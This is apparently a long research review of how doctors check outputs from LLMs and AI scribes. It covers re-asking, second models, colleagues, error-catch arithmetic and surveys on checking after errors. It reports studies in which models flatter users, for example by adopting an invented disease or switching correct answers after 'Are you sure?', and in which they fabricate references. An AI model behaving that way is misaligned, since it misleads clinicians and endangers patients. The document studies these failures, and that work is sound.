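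Repeating the question can reveal that the model's answer is unstable. If it recommends a different antibiotic the second time, the doctor knows that at least one answer needs checking. Getting the same answer twice means much less, because a stable model will repeat its errors too. In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), two models gave consistent diagnoses across all 52 test scenarios and reworded versions of them. According to the paper, this shows that the models are stable but not that they are correct.

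Asking a model "Are you sure?" does not reliably help either. In *Too agreeable to be accurate?*, Samsel and colleagues (2026) tested this question on ten LLMs with written diagnostic cases, without adding any clinical information. Di Palma and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell and that more answers changed from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct, but they do not give the size of the effect.

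Two smaller tests do give figures. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* put the same follow-up question to four models on 376 exam questions:

| Model | Answers changed | Share of questions | Net change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22 | 5.9% | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 4.0% | +0.27 |
| Grok | 30 | 8.0% | −0.53 |
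| Qwen | 25 | 6.6% | −0.27 |

After the follow-up question, the four models changed 92 answers in total, for a net loss of about four correct ones, so the question made almost no difference to accuracy. These figures also imply that at least 44 of the 92 changed answers were originally wrong. If a model usually answers such questions correctly, an answer it changes is more suspect than one it keeps, and the doctor should look it up.

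The effect also varies widely between models. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* tested five models on 40 questions about subjects such as ethics, communication and patient safety. When asked "Are you sure?", OpenAI's o1-preview changed 12 of its answers, about three in four of them to a wrong answer, and its score fell from 90% to 78%. The other four models never changed an answer, so they also kept their mistakes. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. But a doctor who doesn't know how a particular model responds to "Are you sure?" can't tell what a changed or unchanged answer means.

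Arguing with the model adds another problem, because the doctor gives it an answer to agree with. One trainee described telling the AI system, "I know it this way and that. What do you think of that?" LLMs are prone to sycophancy, which *SycoEval-EM* (2026) describes as a tendency to align with the user's preferences rather than objective standards. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a model started with the correct diagnosis. A simulated patient then expressed a belief in "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had invented, and within one turn it became the model's top diagnosis.

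Nine of the German trainees described a related problem, false security, which for Dreher and colleagues includes systems that sound certain and admit errors only after the user contradicts them. A model that changes its answer after a correct objection may also change it after a mistaken one, so the doctor can't take its agreement as evidence that the objection was right. Rewording the prompt may not solve this, since Zuo et al. (2026) found that prompt engineering offered limited protection against biased input.

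Asking the model further questions is more useful when the answers point to a source outside it. A doctor can ask which document contains the MRI finding, or which section of a guideline supports a dose, and then open it. The model's reply may also be false, but the doctor can check it quickly.

### Asking a second model

A second model can catch errors that only the first model makes. How many it catches depends on how often the two models make the same mistake, and the second model's overall accuracy can be a poor predictor of that.

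Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a drug is safe for a patient, and each gets 10 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect them to agree on 82 questions and be right on 81 of those. If they are wrong on the same 10 questions, they will agree every time, and checking the first model against the second will catch none of its errors, even though the second is right 90% of the time. If they share five errors, they will agree on 90 questions and be wrong on five of those, or one in 18.

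Different models are likely to share some errors. They learn from similar text, so an outdated recommendation that appears on thousands of web pages may turn up in several models' answers. *The Patient Is Always Right?* cites research by Mo and colleagues which found that models infer what an invented drug does from the form of its name, so two models could give matching descriptions of a drug that doesn't exist. And if the problem is in the question, the doctor will repeat it when asking the second model. The misleading cues in the radiology experiment lowered accuracy in all four models above.

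Pasting the first model's answer into a second model and asking whether it is correct gives the second model a cue to agree. Doctors can avoid some of this influence by giving the second model the original findings in neutral wording, without the first model's answer or their own diagnosis.

When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, which is a good reason to consult a reference. The disagreement doesn't show which one to believe, and asking a third model has the same weaknesses. The tests of LLM reviewers on scribe notes showed that a second model is also poor at finding omissions.

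### How many errors get past the checks?

The number of errors that remain depends on how often the AI system is wrong, how often doctors check and how good their checks are. Let p be the probability that an output is false, v the share of outputs that doctors check, and d the probability that a check catches an error when there is one. Doctors check a share v of the false outputs and catch a share d of those, so they catch vd of all the errors. The rate of uncaught errors is therefore:

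p(1 − vd)

Suppose 10% of 1,000 outputs are false (p = 0.1), doctors check 70% of the outputs (v = 0.7), they catch half of the false ones they check (d = 0.5), and each check takes two minutes. The 70% matches the mean share of outputs that users at the Romanian hospital said they verified line by line, and the 50% is close to the best catch rate in the planted-error experiments. The error rate and the two minutes are illustrative.

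Doctors check 70 of the 100 false outputs and catch 35, leaving 65 uncaught. The uncaught error rate is therefore 6.5% of all outputs, or 0.1 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5). The 700 checks take 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours), or 40 minutes for each error caught. Doctors spend 21 of those hours checking outputs that are true.

Doctors can let fewer errors through by checking more outputs or by using a more thorough check, which will usually take longer. The table compares the two options, assuming that the more thorough check takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors.

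| Approach | Outputs checked | Errors caught | Errors left | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check on 70% | 700 | 35 | 65 | 23 h 20 min |
| Quick check on everything | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 33 h 20 min |
| Thorough check on 70% | 700 | 56 | 44 | 46 h 40 min |

With these assumptions, the quick check catches more errors per hour, but at least 50 errors will remain however diligent the doctors are. Reducing that number requires a check that can catch what the quick one misses. Independence matters most here. If the quick check is asking the same model again, d may be close to zero for some types of error, and extending the check to every output will add hours of work and catch almost none of those errors.

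Checking also takes more time per error caught as the tool becomes more accurate. The time per error caught is the time per check divided by pd. The quick check takes 40 minutes per error caught if 10% of outputs are false, and 400 minutes if 1% are. That may still be worthwhile for a drug dose, where one missed error can be very harmful, but it is harder to justify for the wording of a routine letter.

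The time per check is the least certain part of this calculation. Sun and Sun call verification time-consuming but did not time it, and neither interview study measured how long checks took. A drug lookup might take under a minute, while searching a long hospital record could take much longer. A hospital would therefore need to time its own checks before using the formula to plan staff time.

The formula also assumes that doctors are equally likely to check true and false outputs. In practice, they are more likely to check something that looks wrong. If the same 700 checks include 90 of the 100 false outputs, doctors catch 45 errors and 55 get through. But if the false outputs are unusually fluent and plausible, doctors may check only 50 of them, catching 25 and letting 75 through. Doctors check 70% of outputs in both cases, so a hospital that records only this figure could not tell the two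 cases apart.

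## When does a doctor ask a colleague, and what can the colleague add?

A doctor who doubts an AI answer can also ask a colleague, but this usually takes more effort than looking the claim up. Looking up a dose takes a minute and disturbs nobody, while asking a colleague takes up two people's time. *Value and process of curbside consultations in clinical practice* (2014) reports focus groups with 54 physicians, who said that before asking they had to decide whom to contact, how to reach them and how to find out whether they were free. Many doubts also don't need a colleague, who may just open the same drug reference when asked about a dose.

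### Which doubts suit a colleague?

Colleagues are most useful when no reference contains the answer. Suppose an LLM recommends a blood thinner for an 84-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who often falls. The doctor can confirm in a guideline that the drug is a standard treatment, but still has to judge whether this patient's risk of a stroke outweighs the risk of bleeding. A colleague who has treated many similar patients can help with that.

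The same is true when two guidelines conflict, or when the AI system suggests a disease the doctor has never seen. A specialist may know which more common diseases resemble it and which test tells them apart. In Sun and Sun's inpatient case, the clinicians needed a team meeting and outside specialists to settle on a diagnosis other than the assistant's first choice. Di Palma and colleagues recommend re-examining the evidence whenever doctor and system disagree, and seeking a second opinion when the stakes justify it.

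The physicians in the focus groups valued getting an immediate answer about their own patient and exchanging information. A colleague can ask about something the doctor left out. But a colleague who was not at the consultation can't say whether an AI scribe recorded it correctly.

### How reliable is advice in the corridor?

In an informal or "curbside" consultation, a doctor asks a colleague for advice and the colleague answers without seeing the patient. In a formal consultation, the colleague examines the patient and reads the record. At a multidisciplinary meeting, several specialists discuss the patient, often with the scans and test results in front of them.

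*Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013) tested informal advice at Denver Health, a US public hospital. Between January 2011 and January 2012, hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) received informal questions about 50 patients. They based their advice only on what the doctor asking told them and could not open the patient's record. For 47 of the patients, a different hospitalist did a formal consultation the same day, starting with only the patient's identity and the question. The two hospitalists then compared their information and advice.

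The information in the informal consultation was inaccurate or incomplete for 24 of the 47 patients (51%).

| Result of the formal consultation | Informal information accurate and complete (23 patients) | Informal information inaccurate or incomplete (24 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice differed | 7 (30%) | 19 (79%) |
| Management changed | 6 (26%) | 22 (92%) |
| Major change in management | 0 | 10 (42%) |

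In one case, the doctor had asked when to repeat a chest X-ray. The formal consultation led to a change of antibiotics, because the patient had sepsis and a bacterium resistant to several drugs.

Even with accurate information, the two hospitalists gave different advice about 7 of 23 patients, so some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors. The hospitalists also judged their own consultations, although an independent physician agreed with them in 24 of the 28 cases where they thought management had changed. In practice, a colleague can often open the record, which should make informal advice better than it was in this study.

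The percentages may not apply to other hospitals, but the same problem arises when a doctor doubts an AI's output and asks a colleague. The colleague's advice depends on what the doctor tells them. If the doctor relies on an AI summary that leaves out an allergy, the colleague won't hear about it either. The two may then agree on a prescription without checking the summary.

In *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, Gwiazdon and Stead (2026) surveyed 90 doctors at a US academic hospital about informal advice from colleagues. About 62% of those in internal medicine and 74% of those in infectious diseases said that doctors often document such advice formally. More than 70% of each group had never been formally taught how to ask for it.

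A formal referral gives the specialist more information, but its usefulness still depends partly on the referring doctor's preparation. *Generalist-to-specialist diagnostic consultations in a tertiary hospital* examined 123 consultations that did not meet its criteria. Reviewers attributed this to inadequate testing or interpretation of tests in 39 cases and to inadequate information from the patient in 12. In another 41, the illness was still too undefined to diagnose.

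In *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, independent specialists reviewed treatment recommendations, mostly for knee, spine, hip and shoulder problems, and confirmed only about a third of them. The disagreement alone doesn't show which specialist was right, and patients who seek a second opinion may already have reason to doubt the first.

### What makes a second opinion independent?

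Two doctors can do better than one because they often miss different things. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, measured this with 1,572 online teaching cases. Doctors and medical students worked alone, and each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers combined the lists by weighting each person's first choice 1, second 1/2 and third 1/3, then adding up the weights for each diagnosis.

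For example, if one doctor lists A, B, C and another lists B, D, A, then B scores 1.5, A scores 1.33, D scores 0.5 and C scores 0.33, so the combined top three are B, A and D. Individuals had a correct diagnosis in their top three in 62.5% of cases, pairs in about 75% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Pairs of non-specialists (77.7%) did better than single specialists working on cases in their own field (66.3%).

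Pooling lists helps only if they differ for good reasons. If the second doctor copies the first doctor's list, pooling leaves the ranking unchanged. The participants in this study never spoke to each other and all had the same complete written case, so a quick conversation in the corridor could help much less.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) proposes that when AI agents discuss a case, a later opinion adds assurance only if it goes back to the source material and contributes new evidence, identifies missing information or challenges an unsupported claim. The same test works for opinions from people.

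### What if the colleague sees the AI answer first?

A colleague who hears the AI system's answer before forming a view may anchor on it, so that their own judgement stays too close to it. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested anchoring in two experiments with 27 radiologists. Before each mammogram, the radiologists saw a random number presented as another radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer.

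With the number, the radiologists did no better than chance at telling mammograms with cancer from those without it. They scored 0.46 and 0.48 in the two experiments, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the number, the radiologists in the second experiment scored 0.71. Branch and colleagues suggest hiding the first opinion from the person who gives the second. They present the result as a proof of principle and expect the effect to be weaker under most conditions. Each radiologist read only 12 mammograms, and having to give an estimate before seeing each one may have strengthened the anchor.

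Second readers resisted wrong answers much better in an experiment with real first readings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women on which an AI system or another radiologist had already marked suspicious areas. The first readers made 446 errors across 1,760 readings. The second readers corrected 213 of those errors (48%), but also changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings to incorrect ones.

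These totals combine AI and human first readers. The odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI system, mainly because second readers dismissed its false alarms. They also corrected AI errors more often when they knew that the first reader was an AI system (in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know).

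This is the closest available evidence on how often a colleague corrects an AI error, but it concerns marks on images, and the second readers reviewed every case, whether or not anyone doubted it. No study found so far measures how often consulting a colleague corrects a false output from an LLM.

Experiments with LLMs have tested whether it matters if doctors see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 US physicians to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start or only after working through the case themselves. Mean scores were 85% for those who used it from the start and 82% for those who used it afterwards, and the adjusted difference of 3.0 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated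 Language Agent* (2026) also found similar accuracy with either order.

These results don't rule out anchoring. GPT-4 alone scored nearly 90% in the trial, so physicians who moved towards its answer usually improved. The order is more likely to matter when the answer is wrong, and a doctor who asks a colleague about a doubtful output has reason to suspect an error.

A sensible approach is to describe the patient's findings and ask, "What would you do?" Once the colleague has answered, the doctor can show them the AI system's recommendation and say where it came from. This lets the colleague form an independent view before critically examining the AI output.

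### What if the colleague uses the same tool?

A colleague who consults the same AI system may repeat its error. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* describes a trial at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan that gave physicians up to two minutes to diagnose each of 16 written cases. One group also saw an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports that 70.2% of that group's diagnoses matched the list, compared with 55.1% in the group that didn't see it. When the list was wrong, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw it matched it. Some of these matches would have happened anyway, but two doctors with the same wrong list are more likely to agree on a wrong diagnosis.

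Agreement between users of the same tool is therefore hard to interpret. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 (where 1 is complete agreement) when they used the tool. They may have become more accurate, started to share the tool's errors, or both. Disagreement with the tool was more informative. When at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted it, they were right in 76 of 86 instances (88%).

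Sharing a tool does not always make people's errors more alike. *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, found that participants who had AI help during the task made more varied errors than those without it. Combining their diagnoses also improved accuracy more than combining those of the unaided participants. Perhaps the AI system prevented mistakes that many would otherwise have made.

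A tool from another company does not guarantee an independent check either. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult cases from real patients. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The benchmark focuses on cases where leading models fail, so they probably share errors less often on routine questions.

The colleague's opinion can also become less independent if they type the first doctor's diagnosis into an LLM. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case before considering the physician's view. Its own list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases where it had received the physician's answers, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where it had not.

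### Do doctors think less of colleagues who use AI?

A doctor who worries about looking incompetent may not ask a colleague, or may ask without mentioning the AI system. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested how clinicians judge a physician who uses AI in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*. In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine, a US health system, each read one of three versions of a case in which a physician recommends a new diabetes drug. The physician used no AI, used generative AI as the main decision aid, or used it as an extra check.

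The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill on a seven-point scale at 5.93 without AI, 4.99 with AI as a check and 3.79 with AI as the main aid, even though the recommendation was identical in all three versions. The score averaged ratings of the physician's management skills and of how appropriate the recommendation was. The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for accurate assessment (4.30 out of 7).

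The participants were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians at one health system, and they judged a single routine case. Attitudes may also have softened since 2024 as more doctors have started using AI. Patients may disapprove too. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults rated physicians who used AI, even for administrative work, as slightly less competent.

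Neither experiment tested whether doctors conceal their use of AI, but the ratings give doctors a reason to do so. A doctor might ask a colleague, "Could this be antiphospholipid syndrome?" without saying that an LLM suggested it. The colleague may then treat the suggestion as the doctor's own judgement and examine it less critically, as the second readers did when they didn't know the marks came from an AI system.

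Asking about a doubtful output could be less socially damaging than these ratings suggest. In the version with AI as a check, the AI system checked the physician's decision, whereas a doctor who asks a colleague about a doubtful output is checking the AI system. Colleagues might see that as good judgement, though Yang and colleagues did not test this. The specialists in the 2014 focus groups also said they felt honoured when colleagues asked for their advice.

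### Trainees and doctors who work alone

Trainees have a supervisor to ask, and they often do. Residents and interns made 33 of the 47 informal requests in the Denver study. They may ask less often when they use an AI system. In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, doctors assessing wrist injuries consulted a senior in 11% of cases with an AI tool and 21% without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the tool is wrong, a trainee who doesn't ask loses a chance for someone else to notice the error.

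Senior doctors often advise by phone. *A Data Model for Teleconsultation in Managing High-Risk Pregnancies* describes teaching hospitals where residents give an on-call physician only a summary of the findings, which can lead to worse decisions. A resident who has used an LLM can reduce this risk by reading out the test results and examination findings instead of the model's interpretation of them.

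Doctors who work alone may have to send their questions to a specialist elsewhere. *A web-based telemedicine system for low-resource settings 13 years on* reports a survey of specialists who advise doctors through such a service. The specialists said in 47% of 108 replies that the advice would improve the patient's care, and in 30% that the referring doctor had not supplied adequate information. The most common problem was missing clinical information, followed by inadequate images or test results. A doctor who wants a remote colleague to check an AI answer should therefore send the original results and images rather than an AI-written summary.

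## Does meeting one false output change how much clinicians check afterwards?

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many clinicians check AI output more carefully after finding an error in it. However, both surveys rely on respondents' accounts of their own checking, and neither followed anyone over time.

### What the Romanian users reported

Among the 56 regular users in the Romanian hospital survey, the 36 who had met a clinically relevant error said they checked a mean of 74.1% of AI output line by line, compared with 63.5% for the 20 who had not. The difference is 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 20.5), so the true difference could be close to zero or about twice the observed one. The two groups' answers also overlap a great deal. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen user who had met an error would report more checking than one who hadn't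 about two times in three.

Stoiacovici and colleagues found that higher trust went with less checking, with a rank correlation of −0.31 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). This is consistent with an error lowering a clinician's trust and lower trust leading to more checking, but some of the correlation is built into the questionnaire. Two of the five statements in the trust score are about checking. One is that the respondent would trust an AI-drafted discharge summary after a brief read-through. The other is that AI output needs word-by-word checking, and agreeing with it lowers the trust score. People who think AI text needs little checking will therefore score higher on trust and are also likely to check less.

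### Do errors lead to checking, or does checking find errors?

The survey asked whether users had "ever found" a clinically relevant error. Clinicians who check more text will find more errors, even if finding one never changes how much they check. A small calculation shows how large a gap this could produce.

Suppose 100 users check 53% of their AI text and another 100 check 88%, which gives about the same mean and spread as in the survey. All of them have received the same amount of text with the same error rate, and a user who checked everything would have found an average of 1.5 errors by now. If errors turn up at random, the probability that a user who checks a share v has found at least one is:

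1 − e^(−1.5v)

This gives 55% for the lighter checkers and 73% for the heavier ones, or 64% overall, the same as in the survey.

| | Have found an error | Have not found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Users who check 53% | 55 | 45 |
| Users who check 88% | 73 | 27 |
| Mean share checked | 73% | 66% |

In this example, users who have found an error check about 7 points more than the others, even though nobody changed their habits after finding one. The survey's gap is larger, at 10.6 points, but 7 is well within its confidence interval. The data are therefore compatible with errors having no effect on checking.

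Other differences between users could widen or narrow the gap. A careful person may both check more and recognise more errors. Weekly use ranged from half an hour to almost nine hours, and heavy users will meet more errors but may have less time to check each one. The comparison did not adjust for carefulness or hours of use.

The survey could also understate the effect of an error. Only people who still used AI got the questions about checking and errors, and the published comparison covers only those who used it at least weekly. It therefore leaves out doctors who stopped using AI after meeting a dangerous error.

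### How many errors would the extra checking catch?

If the whole 10.6-point difference is a response to meeting an error, its effect on patients depends on the share of errors that a check catches, as in the earlier formula for uncaught errors, p(1 − vd). The table assumes that 10% of outputs are false and uses three possible values for that share.

| Errors that a check catches (assumed) | Left per 1,000 outputs at 63.5% checked | Left per 1,000 outputs at 74.1% checked | Difference |
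|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| 50% | 68 | 63 | 5 |
| 88% | 44 | 35 | 9 |

The 16% and 50% are close to the lowest and highest catch rates in the planted-error experiments. The 88% corresponds to the fall in significant errors that *For the record* reports after people reviewed speech-recognition notes. It is probably too optimistic for fluent LLM text.

If checks catch half of the errors, the extra checking removes about 5 of the 68 errors that would otherwise get through. At the ends of the survey's confidence interval, it would remove less than one or about ten. Raising the catch rate would help more, as in the earlier comparison of quick and thorough checks. At 88%, a clinician who still checked 63.5% of outputs would let 44 errors through, 24 fewer than at 50%. Meeting an error might well also make clinicians check better, for example by teaching them to compare every dose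 with the drug chart, but the survey measured only how much they checked.

### What people say they would do after one fabricated reference

*The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) asked 373 medical students, doctors and faculty in Pakistan to imagine finding one fabricated reference in an AI-generated text. Just over half (54.2%) said they would remove that reference and keep using the rest. Another 26.5% would verify all the remaining content before using it, and 16.9% would carry on because they expect occasional errors.

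Of the same 373 people, 85.8% (320) said they had found AI-generated information to be false in the past and that this had changed how they used AI. Yet 59.2% (221) said they usually do not verify outputs before use. These two groups add up to 541, so at least 168 people gave both answers, which is more than half of those who said that false information had changed their use.

The answers don't necessarily contradict each other. A respondent may have stopped asking for references, switched to another tool or limited AI to language editing. Or they may have checked everything for a few weeks and then gone back to their old habits. The survey had no question about what had changed or for how long.

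Some answers may also be imprecise. In total, 350 people said they had confirmed that an AI output was false, including those who did not change their use. But 150 said they had never heard that AI may generate fabricated scientific information, so at least 127 people gave both answers. Some of them may have seen only ordinary mistakes rather than fabricated information. Others may not have read the options closely, and the researchers did not test whether people understood the questions.

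People who use AI every day have presumably met more false outputs than occasional users. If each encounter led to lasting extra checking, we would expect daily users to verify more, but 60.4% of them usually did not verify, compared with 57.4% of the others. This is only weak evidence against a lasting effect, because people who don't spend time checking may also find it easier to use AI every day. At the end of the questionnaire, 46.4% of respondents said taking part had made them more likely to verify outputs, but the researchers did not follow up to see whether they did.

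The sample limits how far these figures apply to doctors in general. Sajjad and colleagues recruited through WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn in May 2026. About a quarter of the respondents were medical students, 97% had taken part in research, and 71% came from one province, Punjab. The questions were about academic and research work, and a doctor who leaves a doubtful reference in a manuscript may still look up every drug dose before prescribing.

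After 24 responses, the researchers also added questions to the survey on gender, the purpose of AI use and whether respondents disclose that use, then contacted those 24 people again for the missing answers. None of the added questions was about checking, so the change does not directly affect the figures above. But contacting respondents again seems inconsistent with the description of the survey as anonymous, and it suggests that the team knew how to reach the first respondents.

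### Is it enough to remove the fabricated reference?

Removing only the fabricated reference is sensible if it was an isolated error, but risky if it is a sign that the model handled the whole topic badly. A doctor can use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation after new evidence, to work out how much one fabrication should change their expectations.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a model's answers are good and 20% are bad, and that 2% of the references in the good answers and 30% of those in the bad answers are fabricated. The 30% is close to a finding by Chelli and colleagues, cited by Sajjad and colleagues, that GPT-4 fabricated 28.6% of the references it produced for systematic reviews. Tools that search the literature before answering should fabricate fewer.

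If we take one reference at random from each of 1,000 answers, we expect 16 fabricated references from the 800 good answers and 60 from the 200 bad ones. The expected rate is therefore 76 in 1,000, or 7.6%.

A doctor opens one reference in an answer and finds that it is fabricated. Since 60 of the 76 fabricated references come from bad answers, the probability that this is a bad answer rises from 20% to 79%. The expected rate for the next reference is therefore:

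0.79 × 30% + 0.21 × 2% ≈ 24%

If a doctor finds one fabricated reference in an answer that has nine others, about two of those nine will also be fabricated on average, and the chance that at least one is fabricated is about four in five. Before the discovery, that chance was about one in three. A doctor who removes only the fabricated reference they found will usually leave another in the text.

The chance that another reference is fabricated depends on how the doctor found the first one. If they had already opened four other references that were real, the chance that the next one is fabricated would be about 16%. If they had opened every reference and found only one fabricated, removing it would leave no invented references. The sentence it supported would still lack evidence, so the doctor would need to find a real source for it or delete it.

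The result also depends on how much the model's errors cluster in particular answers. If every answer had the same 7.6% rate of fabricated references, finding one would not make the next reference more likely to be false, and the doctor would have no new reason to check the others. Some clustering is plausible, because a model is more likely to fabricate things where its training text is sparse. Researchers could test this by counting the fabricated references in each answer, since an overall rate does not show whether they cluster.

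A doctor can use the same reasoning to decide which outputs to check after an error elsewhere. If an AI scribe invents a physical examination for a telephone consultation, the cause is probably the type of consultation, so the doctor should read the examination section of every telephone note. Reading all notes slightly more carefully would take more time and might catch fewer of these errors.

### When is it reasonable to carry on?

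The 16.9% who would carry on because they expect occasional errors could be making a sound decision, because checking takes time and some errors matter very little.

Suppose opening a reference takes one minute and always reveals whether it exists. At a fabrication rate of 7.6%, a doctor must open about 13 references to find a fabricated one, so checking is worthwhile if avoiding one fabricated reference is worth more than 13 minutes of the doctor's time. After the doctor finds one, the rate is 24%, and the threshold falls to about 4 minutes.

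Finding a fabricated reference changes the right decision only for work with moderate stakes, such as slides for an informal teaching session. In rough personal notes, a fabricated reference might waste only a minute or two of the doctor's time later, so it makes sense to carry on as before even after finding one. For a hospital guideline, avoiding a false reference is worth far more than 13 minutes, so the doctor should have been checking from the start. The vignette gave no information about the stakes, and respondents may have had different kinds of work in mind.

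Selective checking can be just as reasonable in clinical documentation. The Romanian users estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day, and checking every line of a long discharge summary could take up much of that time. They don't appear to have been naively confident in AI, since their mean trust score was 44 out of 100 and 73% were concerned about factual errors. Stoiacovici and colleagues accept that these users may have concentrated on the passages they considered error-prone and skimmed the rest.

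Users outside medicine describe something similar. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study with 192 participants, reports that people adjust their trust in an LLM to the context, and it recommends that they also decide how much to verify based on context. This would be calibrated reliance if people judge correctly which outputs are risky, but a study of people's own accounts can't establish that they do.

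### How could a hospital tell selective checking from complacency?

Selective checkers skip outputs that are less likely to be wrong or would do less harm if they were, while complacent users skip outputs because they are tired, in a hurry or used to the tool being right. A hospital needs to know what is in the skipped outputs to tell the two groups apart.

The most direct test of whether clinicians choose well which outputs to check is to have an independent reviewer compare a random sample of the unchecked ones with the source. Suppose 10% of all outputs contain a serious error. If the rate among unchecked outputs is 2%, clinicians are choosing well. If it is 10%, they are doing no better than chance, and a higher rate would suggest that the false outputs looked more convincing than the true ones. The reviewer must not know which outputs clinicians checked, and should look for omissions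 as well as false statements.

A hospital could also examine when clinicians check less. Clinicians who check selectively should check more when the risk is higher, for instance when a patient has a long list of drugs or the vendor has just changed the model. If they check less at the end of a shift, whatever the document contains, fatigue is a more likely explanation than selective checking.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports this kind of decline in a user study of an LLM planning tool outside medicine. Participants rated their habit of verifying at 5.3 out of 7. They often checked intermediate results early in the session, but checked less in the second half as they hurried to finish. Their trust during the session was also higher than the trust in LLMs they had reported beforehand (5.5 against 3.6 out of 7). Clinicians may behave differently because they have patients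 to protect. But the gap between the participants' self-rating and their behaviour is a reason to be cautious about the Romanian figures, which are also self-estimates.

Editing records are easier to collect than records of checking, but they don't reliably show how carefully a physician checked. In the two-month scribe pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians left 14.9% of the notes with editing data unchanged. On average, individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words. Some of this variation probably reflects differences between specialties, since the median was 34.4% in otolaryngology and 8.3% in family practice. A physician may read every line of a good draft and change only 2% of the words, or rewrite half of them for style and still miss a wrong dose.

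### Do clinicians check less as they get used to a tool?

Two large studies of AI scribes follow the same clinicians over time, which avoids some of the problems of comparing different people in a survey. However, both measure editing rather than checking.

In the conference paper *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) tracked 1,868 physicians in a US academic health network as they gained access to an AI scribe made by Abridge. The estimated share of AI text that physicians accepted without editing was 4.0 percentage points higher after 2–5 months than in their first month, and 10.8 points higher after 6–12 months. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin interpret this as physicians relying more on the scribe as they gain experience.

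However, these estimates are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The paper reports that the raw acceptance rate stayed at 80–90% from the moment physicians gained access. The estimated rise among primary care physicians after 6–12 months is 30.5 points, which is impossible from a starting point above 80%. The analysis probably counts at least some months without the scribe as zero acceptance, because the paper also describes acceptance as jumping from zero when access began. If so, part of the rise comes from physicians starting to use the scribe, and their editing may have changed very little.

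Even if editing really did fall, the cause could be something other than less checking. The vendor may have improved the drafts, or physicians may have learned to say more aloud during consultations, which gives the scribe better material. Aslim and colleagues did find that the average recording was about three minutes longer after 6–12 months.

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study, found almost no change in editing between the first two months of use and later months among 1,295 clinicians. The median time spent editing a note was 84.0 seconds in the first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The share of notes with no recorded edits was 42.4% at first and 41.2% later.

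The researchers could not tell whether clinicians accepted the unedited notes, corrected them later in the record system or discarded them, and each possibility means something different for safety. The timer ran from the first edit to the last, so it missed any reading before the first change and included pauses. Some of the authors work for the vendor, although Sanmark and colleagues say the person who did the statistical analysis does not.

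Editing did not increase over time in the Swedish data or the raw US figures, and it did not clearly decline either. Clinicians who use a scribe for a year will almost certainly meet errors in its notes, so editing should have increased if each error made them permanently more careful and more care led to more corrections. Without a clear decline, there is also little support for the idea that clinicians gradually stop correcting drafts. Opposite effects could cancel out, for example if clinicians check closely for a few days after an error and then slowly relax.

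Neither study recorded when a clinician met a serious error, and no study found so far compares the same clinicians' checking before and after one. The data to do so may already exist. Abridge's scribe lets physicians highlight part of a note to see the matching passage of the transcript, and a record of how often they do this would be a much better measure of checking than the number of words they change. Researchers could compare a physician's use of this feature in the weeks before and after they corrected a wrong drug or dose, with colleagues who used the same scribe but made no such correction as a comparison group. They could also use the records to see how long any extra checking lasted.

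## When do clinicians stop using a tool, and when is stopping the right choice?

A doctor who finds that an AI scribe has wrongly written "Continue tacrolimus" in a draft note can discard that draft and type the note. They can also stop using the scribe for transplant patients but keep it for sore throats, switch to another company's scribe, or give up AI altogether. People may call any of these abandonment, but the consequences differ, because retyping one note takes a few minutes, while giving up AI also means losing it for the tasks it does well.

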